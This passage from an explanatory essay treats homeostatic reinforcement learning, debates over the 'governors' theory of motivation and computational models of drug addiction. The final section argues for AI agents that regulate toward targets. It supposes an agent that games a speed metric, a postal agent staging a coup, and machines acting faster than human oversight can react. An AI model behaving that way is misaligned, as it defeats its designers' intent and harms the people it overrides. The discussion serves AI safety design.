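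The formula doesn't require any part of the brain to store the set point. A newer copy of *Re SMTM* directs readers to research on "settling points", levels at which opposing processes balance, like the glucose level in the earlier pancreas example. Keramati and Gutkin had already argued that one can describe such a system by a drive that is lowest at the settling point. Slime Mold Time Mold, by contrast, treat the set point as a working part of each governor.

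### When seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, in a specific sense. Animals value a reward less the later it comes. Let γ be the factor by which each step of delay reduces its value, and let the drive start at *D*₀ and pass through *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on until it reaches zero. The total discounted reward is

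(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The animal can't change *D*₀, its starting drive. If γ is less than one, it therefore gets the most reward by minimising the sum in the second bracket, which is its total discounted drive.

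Discounting is essential to the proof. Suppose one animal goes from 4 units short to 2 and then to 0, while another goes from 4 to 6 and then to 0. With γ = 0.9, the first receives a total reward of 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6 and the second −20 + 0.9 × 36 = 12.4. Without discounting, both receive 16, so the second animal's detour into greater hunger does not reduce its total reward.

But discounting also limits what stability means. With γ = 0.5, an animal would rather spend two steps at its set point and then one step 5 units away than spend all three steps 2 units away, because its total discounted drive is 6.25 in the first case and 7 in the second. If a deviation of 5 is fatal, the animal that maximises its reward dies. Ashby's requirement that essential variables stay within limits is therefore stricter than the stability Keramati and Gutkin proved.

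A simulation tested whether a learner would avoid extreme states. An agent that began 30 units from its set point, with no knowledge of which actions were good, never went more than 40 units away in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that each ran 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. The simulation contained no deadly limit, however, so an agent that could survive deviations only up to 50 units would have been at some risk while it learned.

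The proof is also limited to paths that end at the set point, although the algebra works for endless paths too if the drive stays bounded. It further requires that the animal's estimate of what an outcome will do to its body be right on average. The animal has to rely on an estimate because its brain must assess food before the gut has absorbed it.

Under the formula, an animal also gains nothing by creating a need in order to satisfy it. With γ = 0.9, an animal that lets itself go from 0 to 4 units short loses 16 in reward, and the meal that restores it one step later gives back only 14.4. For Slime Mold Time Mold, by contrast, happiness can't go below zero, so the hunger takes no happiness away and the meal adds some. They recommend getting hungry, cold or tired and then promptly correcting it as a way to become happier. They think people don't spend their lives doing this because no governor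 votes for happiness.

### Anger and anxiety

Byrnes doubts that emotions are error signals. A thirsty person doesn't look for ways to become thirstier, but Byrnes points out in *Re SMTM* that angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, and anxious people dwell on everything that might go wrong. If anger leads to brooding, and brooding turns up new grievances that increase the anger, the feedback is positive.

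A defender of governors can answer that the loop includes other people as well as the angry person. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that anger signals an error in some social variable, perhaps how well others treat the person. Brooding may make the person angry enough to confront the offender, whose apology then ends the anger. A positive loop would then be part of a larger negative one, as in a nerve impulse.

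This answer is plausible for some quarrels, and it can be tested, since it predicts that amends from the offender should reduce anger more than an equally pleasant distraction does. But it doesn't explain a grudge against someone who has died, or a worry that returns every night without leading to any action. A defender could call these broken governors, like an automatic pilot connected backwards. Without independent evidence of a fault, though, that reply would make the theory impossible to disprove.

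Byrnes explains anxiety with two signals. One makes worrying unpleasant, which discourages it and so opposes the anxiety. The other pulls attention back to the worry, even against the person's will, and can increase the anxiety. This account seems better than treating the whole emotion as one error signal, because it can explain how anxiety fades in one person and spirals in another, depending on which signal is stronger.

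Slime Mold Time Mold already treat curiosity as an exception. Satisfying it often produces more curiosity, so they suggest that it is a special drive that favours the actions with the least certain consequences. Anger and anxiety may need similar treatment. The objection is much weaker against Keramati and Gutkin, who define reward by the state of the body and don't claim that every emotion is an error.

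### Pleasure and relief

Drinking when thirsty is pleasant because it ends something unpleasant. The pleasure of laughing at a joke or looking at a fine view is harder to explain this way. Byrnes objects that attributing the pleasure of a view to a prior shortage of views, which one can always do, is close to a tautology. He thinks pleasure is a brain signal that something good is happening, and that correcting an imbalance is one important case of this.

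The best way to defend a supposed need is to show that it behaves like one. A month without scenic views should make the next one more enjoyable, and a long day of them should leave a person indifferent or worse. But novelty could produce the same pattern, so the experimenter would also want evidence of a variable that drifts when the person goes without them.

Slime Mold Time Mold think people enjoy roller coasters and saunas because they can safely correct the fear or heat, and this relief feels good. Byrnes thinks people enjoy the experience itself, since bodily arousal can be pleasant. If the pleasure comes mainly from relief, it should peak as the ride ends, whereas Byrnes's explanation allows it to peak during the steepest drop. Byrnes also doubts Slime Mold Time Mold's suggestion that comfort makes people depressed, because episodes of depression often follow something bad, such as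 a bereavement.

Even for thirst, water can correct the deficit without giving pleasure. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty birds had learned to peck a green key for water. The key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. The first group quickly switched to the yellow key, then pecked less as their thirst faded. The second group never switched, although the water would have corrected the same deficit. Yet in related tests, how soon the birds stopped depended on the total amount of water, however it was delivered.

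Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain calculates reward from taste and other sensations in the mouth, which predict how food or water will affect the body, while the actual effect determines when the need ends. This could also explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but has no calories. The account answers Byrnes well in cases where a sensation has come to represent the correction of a need.

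Rich food is harder for the theory to explain. Keramati and Gutkin account for animals eating it beyond their needs by adding a bonus, *T*, to the reward. If *T* is 4 for the 2-unit meal in the table, the punishment of −4 at the set point becomes 0, and the eater behaves as if the set point were 1 unit higher. The bonus describes overeating well, but it is a reward that doesn't come from a fall in drive, and Byrnes said the theory lacked rewards of this kind. Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that they can't yet explain social rewards or the appeal of novelty, so the theory leaves out much of human pleasure.

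### Needs that have not arisen

Someone about to watch a long film may refuse a drink so that they won't need the toilet partway through. Byrnes asks how the bladder governor could influence this choice when its error is currently zero. The objection would be decisive if governors voted only on their current errors, but Slime Mold Time Mold also consider votes based on the change in error that an action will cause. People avoid an electric fence even when they are not in pain, so some kind of prediction must be involved.

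Keramati and Gutkin show how an animal could learn to counter a disturbance before it happens. They simulated an experiment in which rats received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent learned the same response because warming early reduced its total deviation from normal temperature over the following day, even though its temperature was normal when it had to act.

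Prediction therefore answers the objection, but it makes governors much more complicated than thermostats. The bladder governor has to connect a drink now with discomfort two hours later in a crowded cinema. Either every governor has its own model of the world or they all share one. Slime Mold Time Mold also leave open whether a governor learns while its error is zero. For example, a cold person who walks up to a campfire discovers that it warms the body, but the governor that prevents overheating may or may not record this too.

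### Whether governors vote or supply reward

Byrnes suggests that governors influence actions only indirectly, by contributing to a reward signal that a general learning system uses to select actions. He thinks this better fits the fact that people learn many things, such as spelling, that serve no particular need.

Slime Mold Time Mold argue against reward with the example of a mouse whose cage keeps changing temperature. A red lever warms the cage and a blue one cools it. If the mouse starts out too hot, it learns that blue is good and red is bad, which is useless once the cage gets cold. They think each governor instead records how actions affect its own variable. The governors against heat and cold can both record that the blue lever cools the cage, and then the first votes for pressing it and the second votes against.

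This argument works only against a learner that stores one fixed value for each lever. With the squared drive, lowering the temperature by 1 unit earns a reward of 9 − 4 = 5 when the mouse is 3 units too hot and 9 − 16 = −7 when it is 3 units too cold. A learner that knows what the lever does can calculate either reward. Byrnes similarly says that the brain assigns value to expected consequences, such as relief from cold, as well as to actions.

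Voting and reward can produce the same choices. Suppose a hot drink reduces thirst from 3 units to 2, reduces cold from 2 to 1 and raises bladder discomfort from 0 to 1. The squared errors for thirst and cold then fall by 5 and 3, and the one for bladder discomfort rises by 1. If each governor casts votes equal to the fall in its own squared error, the drink gets 7 votes in total. A learner whose drive is the sum of the squared errors also expects a reward of 7.

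Brain anatomy doesn't settle the matter either. Slime Mold Time Mold think the votes probably meet in the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, and Byrnes thinks his motivational signals probably arrive there too. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to explain how the body's state changes the value of what an animal has learned. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt and dopamine, a chemical that many neuroscientists think carries a teaching signal about reward. If the dopamine response to salt depends on how much salt the body needs, that fits a reward signal built from bodily needs, but it doesn't rule out voting by governors.

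An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the reward signal without changing any need. Experimenters would give a rat two levers that deliver identical sips of salty water, and stimulate its dopamine neurons whenever it presses the left one. They would then stop both the water and the stimulation, and test which lever the rat prefers when it is short of salt, and again when it is thirsty but has plenty of salt. Both levers would have had the same effect on the body, so each governor should have the same record for both, and a rat controlled only by the governors' votes should have no preference. If a shared reward signal has trained the rat, it should prefer the left lever.

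The rat's needs have to vary because the stimulation might imitate relief from one particular need. A preference that appears only when the rat lacks salt would suggest that the stimulation had altered the salt governor's record, while one that persists whatever the rat needs would favour shared reward. Rodents will press a lever for dopamine stimulation alone, which already makes pure voting doubtful. However, a lack of preference would not prove that governors vote, because a learner that stores only what each lever does to the body, and works out the reward when it chooses, would also treat the levers alike.

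## Feedback accounts of addiction

Some drug users take more and more, even though the body's tendency to correct deviations should limit their use. A drug pushes mood away from its usual level, and other processes push it back toward that level. One group of theories holds that this correction itself drives the increase. Others attribute the increase to a fault in how the brain learns or, in the case of alcohol, to the drinker's own struggle to stay in control.

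### Opponent processes

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain automatically opposes any strong feeling, pleasant or unpleasant. In their theory, as described in *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (Koob, 2013), a drug sets off a pleasant "a-process" that starts soon after the dose and closely follows the drug's effect. The a-process sets off an unpleasant "b-process", which starts late and builds and fades slowly. The user's feeling at any moment is the difference between the two. With repeated use, the a-process weakens and the b-process grows.

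Suppose the a-process raises mood by 10 points while the drug is active and, for simplicity, does not weaken with repeated use. In a new user, the b-process might lower mood by 3 points, so the user feels 7 points better than normal on the drug and 3 points worse than normal once it has worn off. After months of use, the b-process might lower mood by 9 points, so the same dose lifts the user by only 1 point and then leaves them 9 points below normal.

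The low comes from the delay in the b-process. If this correction ended when the drug's effect ended, it would weaken the high without leaving a low. The b-process resembles the regulator that acted on an old reading and kept correcting after the deviation had gone. *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision* reports a similar rise and fall in a simulated foraging animal.

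The theory explains why the high fades and why someone in withdrawal wants another dose. It explains less clearly why use should keep growing, because if the b-process has time to fade completely, the next dose starts from a normal mood.

### A baseline that sinks

The neuroscientists George Koob and Michel Le Moal argued that frequent users take each new dose before the b-process from the last one has faded, so their baseline mood sinks slightly with each dose. Levy, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, describe this as a shift from taking a drug to "feel high" to taking it to "feel normal".

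Koob and Le Moal called this an allostatic state, meaning a chronic departure from the normal operating level. They attributed it to the brain's reward circuits becoming less responsive and its stress circuits becoming more active. The stress circuits use corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a signalling molecule that helps start the body's stress response, and dynorphin, which produces low mood in people and avoidance in animals.

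The sinking baseline brings a craving for relief. *Neuroplasticity of the extended amygdala in opioid withdrawal and prolonged opioid abstinence* (Kaplan and Thompson, 2023) distinguishes this from craving for reward. People who crave reward plan to have a little but can't stop once they start, while those who crave relief can't keep from starting again even when they plan to have none.

### A correcting loop inside an amplifying one

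An invented example shows how doses that each correct a deficit can add up to runaway. Suppose that a user's mood is below normal every morning and that the user takes exactly the dose *d* that restores it. The drug hides the deficit for the day without removing it. By the next morning a share *r* of the old deficit remains, and the dose has added a further *c* times *d*. The next dose therefore has to be

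(*r* + *c*) · *d*.

With *r* = 0.9, the result depends on how much harm each dose does.

| *c* | Next dose | Dose after 10 days | Dose after 20 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.95 of the last | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | Same as the last | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 times the last | 2.59 | 6.73 |

Within each day, the feedback is negative, because low mood leads to a dose that raises mood. From one day to the next, it is positive, because a larger deficit leads to a larger dose, which leaves a larger deficit. A user who judges the drug by the same day's results sees it work every time, even as the dose grows by 10 per cent a day.

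In this example, smaller or less frequent doses could stop the growth. With *c* = 0.2, a user who relieves half of each morning's deficit needs the same dose every day, and one who relieves less than half needs a smaller dose each day. If the user takes a full dose only every second day, the deficit rises from 1 to 1.1 and then falls to 0.99, so use slowly declines. Both remedies require the user to put up with discomfort on days when a full dose would end it.

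Someone who starts with no deficit would never take a first dose to relieve one. They might take it out of curiosity or because they are with others who use the drug, and after that the feedback loop can continue without either motive.

### Rats with one hour or six hours of cocaine

The main experiment on escalation varied how long rats could take cocaine each day. Serge Ahmed and Koob let rats press a lever to inject themselves through a tube in a vein. Twelve rats had access for one hour a day and twelve for six. Intake stayed level in the one-hour group, but in the six-hour group it rose significantly from the fifth session and remained higher for the rest of the 22 sessions.

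When the experimenters changed the size of each injection, both groups took fewer large injections or more small ones, so their total intake changed little. This looks like regulation around a level. But the six-hour rats took almost twice as much as the others at every injection size. Since the body clears cocaine faster when there is more of it, a rat that steadily takes twice as much is probably holding the drug at roughly twice the level.

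Koob and others then looked for the sinking baseline by implanting electrodes in parts of a rat's brain where weak stimulation is rewarding. They measured the smallest current that the rat would work for, which they call the reward threshold. Addictive drugs lower the threshold, as if adding to the reward from the current, and withdrawal raises it. In rats with access to cocaine for six hours a day, but not in those with one hour, the threshold climbed from one session to the next because it had not returned to normal before the next session began. The rise came before the escalation in cocaine use and correlated strongly with it. Koob describes parallel results for heroin, methamphetamine and nicotine.

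The thresholds rose before intake did, which suggests that the rise was not merely a result of heavier use. However, some other change could have both raised the thresholds and made the rats take more. A stronger test would prevent the thresholds from rising and see whether intake still escalates.

Drugs that block CRF receptors come close to such a test. In rats, they reversed the raised thresholds in nicotine and alcohol withdrawal. They also reduced alcohol intake in dependent rats but not in non-dependent ones. However, in trials published in 2015 and 2016, two of these drugs, pexacerfont and verucerfont, did not reduce craving in patients with alcohol dependence. People may still have a sinking baseline that depends on other molecules, but the trials weaken the case that CRF sustains their craving.

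Nicotine poses a different problem, because rats with 21 hours of access escalated their intake only when they had breaks of one or two days between sessions, and not when they had access every day. In the dose example, breaks instead slow the growth by letting the deficit shrink. A defender of the feedback account could reply that repeated withdrawals during the breaks deepen the deficit, but then the deficit depends on more than how much drug the animal has taken.

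### Cocaine as the correction of a need

In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) modelled the escalation experiments using the idea that reward is a fall in drive. In their model, cocaine quickly raises an internal variable, tentatively linked to dopamine activity, towards its set point. Each injection also raises the set point slightly, and time without cocaine lowers it again.

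In Koob's account the baseline falls, whereas in this one the set point rises. Either change widens the gap between baseline and set point, so researchers can't tell from lever presses alone which has happened. The raised thresholds suggest that the reward system has become less responsive. Yet Keramati and colleagues note that no one had found a fall in the brain's resting dopamine level after escalation, which would have been the simplest sign of a lower baseline.

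The model explains why intake escalates with six-hour daily sessions but not with one-hour sessions. After a one-hour session, the set point recovers completely in the other 23 hours. After a six-hour session it does not, so each session starts from a higher set point than the last. In the simulation, the rise during a session and the recovery after it cancel at three hours a day. Experiments on rats had already found a minimum session length for escalation. The model also predicts that three hours a day should keep an already escalated rat at its high intake but leave a new rat at its low one, which researchers could test.

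A stronger need can also look like compulsion. In one experiment, an electric shock accompanied each injection, and both the one-hour and six-hour rats soon cut back. When the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within 45 minutes, while the one-hour rats were still holding back after three sessions. In the model, neither group knows at first that the shocks have stopped. The six-hour rats find out because their deficit is large enough for them to risk an occasional press.

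A pure deficit theory does not easily explain why a rat that has given up pressing a lever for cocaine starts again after a free injection, which should reduce its need. Keramati and colleagues argue that the rat has learned that the lever no longer works when there is no cocaine in its body, but has had no chance to learn this with cocaine in its body, so the injection brings back the old expectation. After a large injection, pressing peaks only 5 to 10 minutes later, because the drug at first pushes the variable past its set point and more cocaine would push it further.

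### A test with a hidden change of dose

Keramati and colleagues also tested their model against older theories of regulation, in which a rat takes another dose as soon as the drug falls below a fixed level. In their model, a dose is worth taking only if it leaves the rat closer to the set point.

Suppose the set point is 10 and each injection adds 8 units. The model's rat waits until the level falls to 6, because an earlier injection would overshoot the set point by more than the current shortfall. If the experimenter secretly cuts the injection to 1 unit, the rat still waits until 6, but its first press raises the level only to 7. It presses several more times in quick succession to get back to 10, then settles into a steady rhythm. A rat that obeyed the older rule would always press at 10, so the smaller injection would make it press more often, but without an initial burst.

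Keramati and colleagues gave 21 rats injections of 1 milligram for an hour, then cut the dose to 0.125 milligrams without signalling the change. The first two gaps between injections after the change were significantly shorter than the gaps between the tenth and the twentieth, as their model predicted. The result counts against the older rule, but perhaps less than it seems to, because animals often respond faster for a while when an expected reward shrinks or disappears. That could produce a burst whatever the rat is regulating.

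The model's greatest weakness is that nobody can measure the set point separately from the drug taking it is supposed to explain. The model also requires a rat to have a deficit before it has tried cocaine, since otherwise the first dose would have no value. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine, so the model implies that most start with a deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages cause this deficit. They cite the Rat Park experiment of around 1980, in which rats in a large, well-furnished colony drank much less morphine than rats kept alone. The result fits the model, but the colony also gave the rats other things to do, which could have reduced drug taking without filling any deficit.

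### A learning signal that prediction cannot cancel

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed a model of addiction without any deficit. It relies on a standard theory in which the brain learns how much reward each situation leads to, and a brief burst of dopamine carries the error in that prediction. Leaving out the discount for delay, the error is

δ = *R* + *V*(next) − *V*(now),

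where *R* is the reward received and *V* is the reward the learner expects from a situation onwards. After each experience, the learner adds a fraction of δ to *V*(now). Once the prediction is correct, δ is zero and learning stops. This is negative feedback, since a higher prediction reduces the error that raised it.

Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the user expected it. Redish represented this with an extra amount, *D*, that no prediction can remove:

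δ = max[*R* + *V*(next) − *V*(now) + *D*, *D*].

The error can now never fall below *D*, so the value of taking the drug rises for ever.

Suppose the drug gives a reward of 1, *D* is 0.025, nothing of value follows the drug, and the learner adds a tenth of the error to the drug's value after each use. The value reaches 1 after about 35 uses. The value of food would level off there, but the drug's value rises by another 0.0025 with each use. After about 400 more uses, the learner values the drug above an alternative that is actually worth 2, although it enjoys the drug no more than at the start. Each use raises the drug's value, which makes the learner choose it more often.

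In control terms, the value behaves like an integral controller with a faulty sensor. If the controller's thermometer always read slightly below the target temperature, the heating would rise to its maximum. Redish doubted that values grow without limit. He found similar behaviour when dopamine lost 1 per cent of its effect with each use, which kept the values finite.

The model makes several predictions:

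- A rise in price should reduce drug use less than it reduces the use of natural rewards, and the difference should widen with experience. In the simulation, choices of the drug fell about half as steeply as choices of a natural reward.
- Experienced animals should show two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and another at the drug. Other researchers had already found this in rats trained with cocaine.
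- Cocaine should not show blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food normally learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food no longer causes an error. Since cocaine always causes one, the animal should learn about the tone too.

The last prediction failed when Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found in 2007 that rats did show blocking with cocaine, which suggests that their brains could learn to expect at least part of its effect. In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues kept Redish's extra signal but added a reward threshold that rises with long use. Their version predicts blocking, and the rising threshold resembles Koob's deficit.

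Redish's model also doesn't explain why rats space their injections regularly, and he listed the regulation of drug levels among the things he had left out. Keramati and colleagues take the regular spacing as evidence that rats plan each dose. They argue that a rat acting from habit would keep pressing well past the set point, then stop for too long. But in their own explanation of free injections, the amount of cocaine in the body can act as a cue. A habit of pressing whenever that cue drops to a certain strength would also produce regular spacing, so the argument against habit is weaker than they suggest.

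### Bateson's drinker and the bottle

In "The Cybernetics of 'Self'" (1971), Gregory Bateson traced the runaway to the drinker's idea of himself. He returned to symmetrical schismogenesis, in which each side answers the other in kind, and treated the bottle as the drinker's rival. The drinker's pride rests on the belief that he can resist it, and family and friends encourage this belief when they tell him to be strong.

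The drinker cannot win the contest for good. Once he has been sober for some weeks, the challenge is gone and he can no longer prove his strength of will. He then takes a drink to show that he can have one and stop. He fails, and has to try harder next time. The cycle repeats until he reaches what Alcoholics Anonymous calls "bottom".

The first step of Alcoholics Anonymous is to admit that one is powerless over alcohol. Bateson thought that this admission already changes the system. A drinker who has surrendered no longer responds to defeat by trying harder, which removes the link that made the contest escalate. He becomes part of something larger than himself, in a complementary relationship with it. Bateson also thought that drunkenness attracts the drinker partly because it offers a brief version of the same surrender.

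The essay draws on Bateson's acquaintance with drinkers and on the literature of Alcoholics Anonymous, and it reports no measurements. Later evidence gives it mixed support. A Cochrane review by John Kelly, Keith Humphreys and Marica Ferri (2020) found that about 42 per cent of people in programmes that steered them into Alcoholics Anonymous were completely abstinent a year later, compared with about 35 per cent of those in other treatments. But when Kelly and others studied how the fellowship helps, they mostly found that members gained sober friends and became more confident that they could stay sober. Bateson might answer that this confidence differs from the belief that one can have a single drink and stop, but surrender still does not stand out as the reason the fellowship helps.

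Rats escalate their drug intake even though they have no pride to defend, so the contest Bateson described can't be necessary for escalation in general. It could still explain why a person who has been comfortably sober for months decides to test that sobriety, which the rat experiments don't address.

### Craving without pleasure or withdrawal

In 1993, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed another positive loop, incentive sensitisation, which separates "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more and more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a pipe or a street corner. Wanting therefore grows, while liking, which depends on other circuits, stays the same or declines. A person can crave a drug intensely without enjoying it much and without being in withdrawal.

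Koob (2015), in *The dark side of emotion*, objects that there is little independent evidence for separating wanting from liking, but this seems too strong. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine supply to the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they still licked their lips at a sweet taste as normal rats do. Some patients with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, and the urge usually fades when they stop taking the drugs.

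Koob has a better objection about escalation. The standard sign of sensitisation is that the same dose makes a rat run around more each time. If sensitisation caused escalation, the two should occur together, but studies have found that they occur independently. The raised reward thresholds also suggest that the reward system has become less responsive. However, running around is an indirect measure of wanting, and a rat could both get less from ordinary rewards and react more strongly to drug cues.

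Opponent-process theory explains craving by the low that follows a dose, so it has serious difficulty explaining craving without withdrawal. Redish's model has less difficulty because the value of the drug can grow while the pleasure, *R*, stays at 1. Redish noted that value in this model resembles wanting more than liking. In the model by Keramati and colleagues, a cue can remind a rat how to get cocaine, but only a deficit makes the cocaine worth getting.

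### Relapse after withdrawal has ended

The worst of withdrawal usually passes within days or weeks, and in rats, reward thresholds can stay raised for up to a week, but people relapse after months or years. In the dose example, a user who stops completely has less than 1 per cent of the original deficit left after 44 days, so the deficit could not explain a relapse in the second year.

One answer is that part of the deficit lasts much longer. *Impulsivity Derived From the Dark Side* (Zorrilla and Koob, 2019) reports that irritability, a reduced capacity for pleasure and stronger reactions to stress can persist through months of abstinence. A stressful event could then push a person who is only slightly below normal into a state that the drug used to relieve. This may well explain many relapses that follow a bereavement or job loss, but it is a weaker explanation for why someone who feels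 fine relapses after walking past a place where they used to take the drug.

Learning models explain relapse after long abstinence more easily. In Redish's model, the learner revises the value of a situation only by going through it. A year away from the drug and its surroundings therefore leaves the old value unchanged, and that value guides the next choice when the opportunity returns. Incentive sensitisation predicts something similar, because the heightened reaction to cues can outlast withdrawal.

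The clearest evidence that need and craving can change independently comes from research on rats cited by Keramati and colleagues. After days or weeks without cocaine, rats whose intake had escalated took less of the drug than before, but their craving had grown. If a single deficit controlled both intake and craving, they should have fallen together.

In the experiment with free injections, rats whose lever no longer delivered cocaine gradually stopped pressing it over ten days. Keramati and colleagues model these rats as having unlearned the connection between the lever and the drug while still having a high set point. They predict that if the lever starts working again, the rats will return to their escalated intake within a single six-hour session. A treatment that removed craving in this way would therefore leave a patient almost as vulnerable to relapse as before.

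### People who stop without treatment

Many people stop using drugs on their own, which is hard for any theory of runaway to explain. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who came home from Vietnam in 1971. Nearly a fifth of enlisted men had been addicted to heroin or other opiates there. Only about 5 per cent of these addicted men became addicted again in their first year back, and about 12 per cent within three years, though few received treatment.

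The soldiers left behind the places and people they associated with heroin, so their low rate of relapse fits theories that attribute addiction to learned cues. A lowered baseline would have persisted after they returned home. Defenders of a deficit theory could argue that the deficit disappeared quickly, but that would make it harder to attribute relapses years later to the same deficit. They could also argue that the war itself had lowered the soldiers' mood and that coming home raised it.

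Surveys of the general population also find that recovery is common, though slower. In a large American survey that Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues analysed in 2011, half of the people who had ever been dependent on cocaine were no longer dependent about five years after their dependence began. Reaching the same proportion took about 14 years for alcohol and about 26 for nicotine. Household surveys miss people who have died or are in prison, so they probably overstate recovery somewhat, but the error would have to be very large for recovery to be the exception.

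The psychologist Gene Heyman, who reviewed such surveys in 2013, found that roughly the same share of those still dependent stop each year, however long they have been dependent. Redish's model predicts that this share will fall over time, because each use adds to the drug's value and makes other rewards less attractive by comparison. A fall would be likely even without that effect, because the people who find it easiest to stop leave the group first.

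Some models allow for recovery without explaining it. Levy and colleagues simulated a smoker whose reward and stress systems adapt to nicotine, and they included episodes of "healing" that can end the smoking, but the modellers switch these on as an input from outside the feedback loop. Their model also has 21 interacting processes with so many adjustable parameters that, as they acknowledge, the data may not be enough to determine them. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) argues more broadly that models built on reinforcement learning and on the view of addiction as a chronic brain disease may fit poorly with people's experience of addiction.

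Another negative loop may be part of what is missing. Heavier use costs money, strains a marriage and endangers a job, which gives the user reasons to cut down. Heyman found that people who had quit often mentioned money, the law and the respect of their families. The model by Keramati and colleagues can accommodate such reasons because drug seeking remains a plan that a better plan can displace. Redish's model can too, because its learner compares the drug with its alternatives. In the dose example, a user with *c* = 0.2 needs only enough pressure from these outside consequences to keep each dose below half of what would restore normal mood. Someone with no job, savings or marriage left to lose has less of this feedback, so the same drug habit could run away.

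## Artificial agents that aim at a target instead of a maximum

Money trouble or an angry family can restrain a drug user only if it comes in time. Human supervision of automatic machines has the same limit, because some machines act much faster than the people who supervise them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that human criticism of such a machine may come long after it could have made a difference. He thought people could probably understand any machine they built sooner or later, but they may understand it too late to prevent harm, just as a driver may react too late to avoid a wall.

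Supervision is a feedback loop, so it needs information as well as the power to act. Wiener compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient who can't stand because he has no sensation in his legs. The supervisor may have a working off switch and still not know when to use it. Machines that learn are harder to supervise because their makers can't foresee what they will do. In Wiener's time, programs could already learn to beat their programmers at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of play.

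Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it sells, a six-month delay leaves about 1.8 million unsold bottles. A factory that overproduced ten times as fast would leave 18 million after the same delay.

The owner could have programmed the factory to keep 50,000 bottles in stock. It would then have stopped at that level whether or not anyone was watching. Some writers want to build AI agents this way, with the negative feedback inside the agent's own goal.

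### The case for building regulators

Slime Mold Time Mold make the argument in the part of their series on artificial intelligence. They begin with reward maximisers, agents designed to collect as much as possible of some measured quantity. One danger is that the measured quantity is rarely quite what the designer wanted. For example, an agent rewarded for designing fast-moving creatures may design very tall ones that gain speed by falling over. Another danger is that designers who train an agent by approving or rejecting its actions don't know exactly which goal it has learned.

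The danger they consider most serious is that no amount of reward is enough for an agent. For example, if the United States Postal Service rewarded an agent for every package it delivered, the agent would gain by defining "package" and "deliver" as loosely as possible and turning everything within reach into deliveries.

A regulator can reach a point where nothing is left to correct. Suppose the postal agent minimises delivery time instead. Slime Mold Time Mold accept that it might stage a coup to stop people from sending packages, but argue that once there were no packages, its error would be zero and it would stop acting. They add that engineers already rely on control systems in satellites and nuclear plants. These systems can oscillate wildly or even explode, but the damage has limits.

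The coup in the postal example is a disaster for the people it overthrows, even if the agent then becomes inactive. The argument is therefore only that regulators would do less damage than maximisers. Slime Mold Time Mold also warn that regulators can be dangerous, and give Hitler as an example.

They also argue that humans and other animals are all regulators, which proves that a regulator can be intelligent, whereas nobody has shown that a maximiser can be. This is a reason to think the proposal is feasible, but only a weak reason to doubt that intelligent maximisers are possible, because one working design does not rule out others. Aircraft, for example, fly without flapping their wings as birds do.

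Slime Mold Time Mold go too far when they equate regulators with negative feedback and reward maximisers with positive feedback. A chess program can maximise its chance of winning without runaway behaviour. A maximiser becomes part of a positive feedback loop when its gains help it to gain more, as when a firm reinvests its profits. A regulator can also run away if its corrections are too strong or too late.

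The quantity the agent regulates also matters. Slime Mold Time Mold warn against regulating a rate of change, for example by having an agent double the number of plants in a greenhouse every week. If the agent starts with 1,000 plants and meets this target exactly, its error is zero every week, but the number of plants runs away, reaching about a billion after 20 weeks.

### Several needs at once

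Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has developed a version in which the agent has several needs, each with its own target, and both too much and too little count against it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) stress that excess harms the same need the agent was trying to serve, as when someone drinks so much water that it dangerously dilutes their blood.

One simple formula for such an agent is

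reward = −Σ *w*ᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where *w*ᵢ is the importance of need *i*. The square makes the agent attend to whichever need it has neglected most. If all needs are equally important, one more unit for a need that is 10 units short reduces the penalty by 19, from 100 to 81. For a need that is 1 unit short, it reduces the penalty by only 1, and for a need already at its target, it adds 1. Without the square, a unit would be worth the same for every unmet need, so the agent could fill one completely while ignoring the others.

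Some useful things, such as money, have no natural upper target. Pihlakas proposes giving these diminishing returns, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last. He would apply the same principle to safety, because an agent that had to be perfectly certain it had never caused harm could use all its resources on checking. He considers bounded goals necessary but not sufficient for safety.

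### Minimising is not enough

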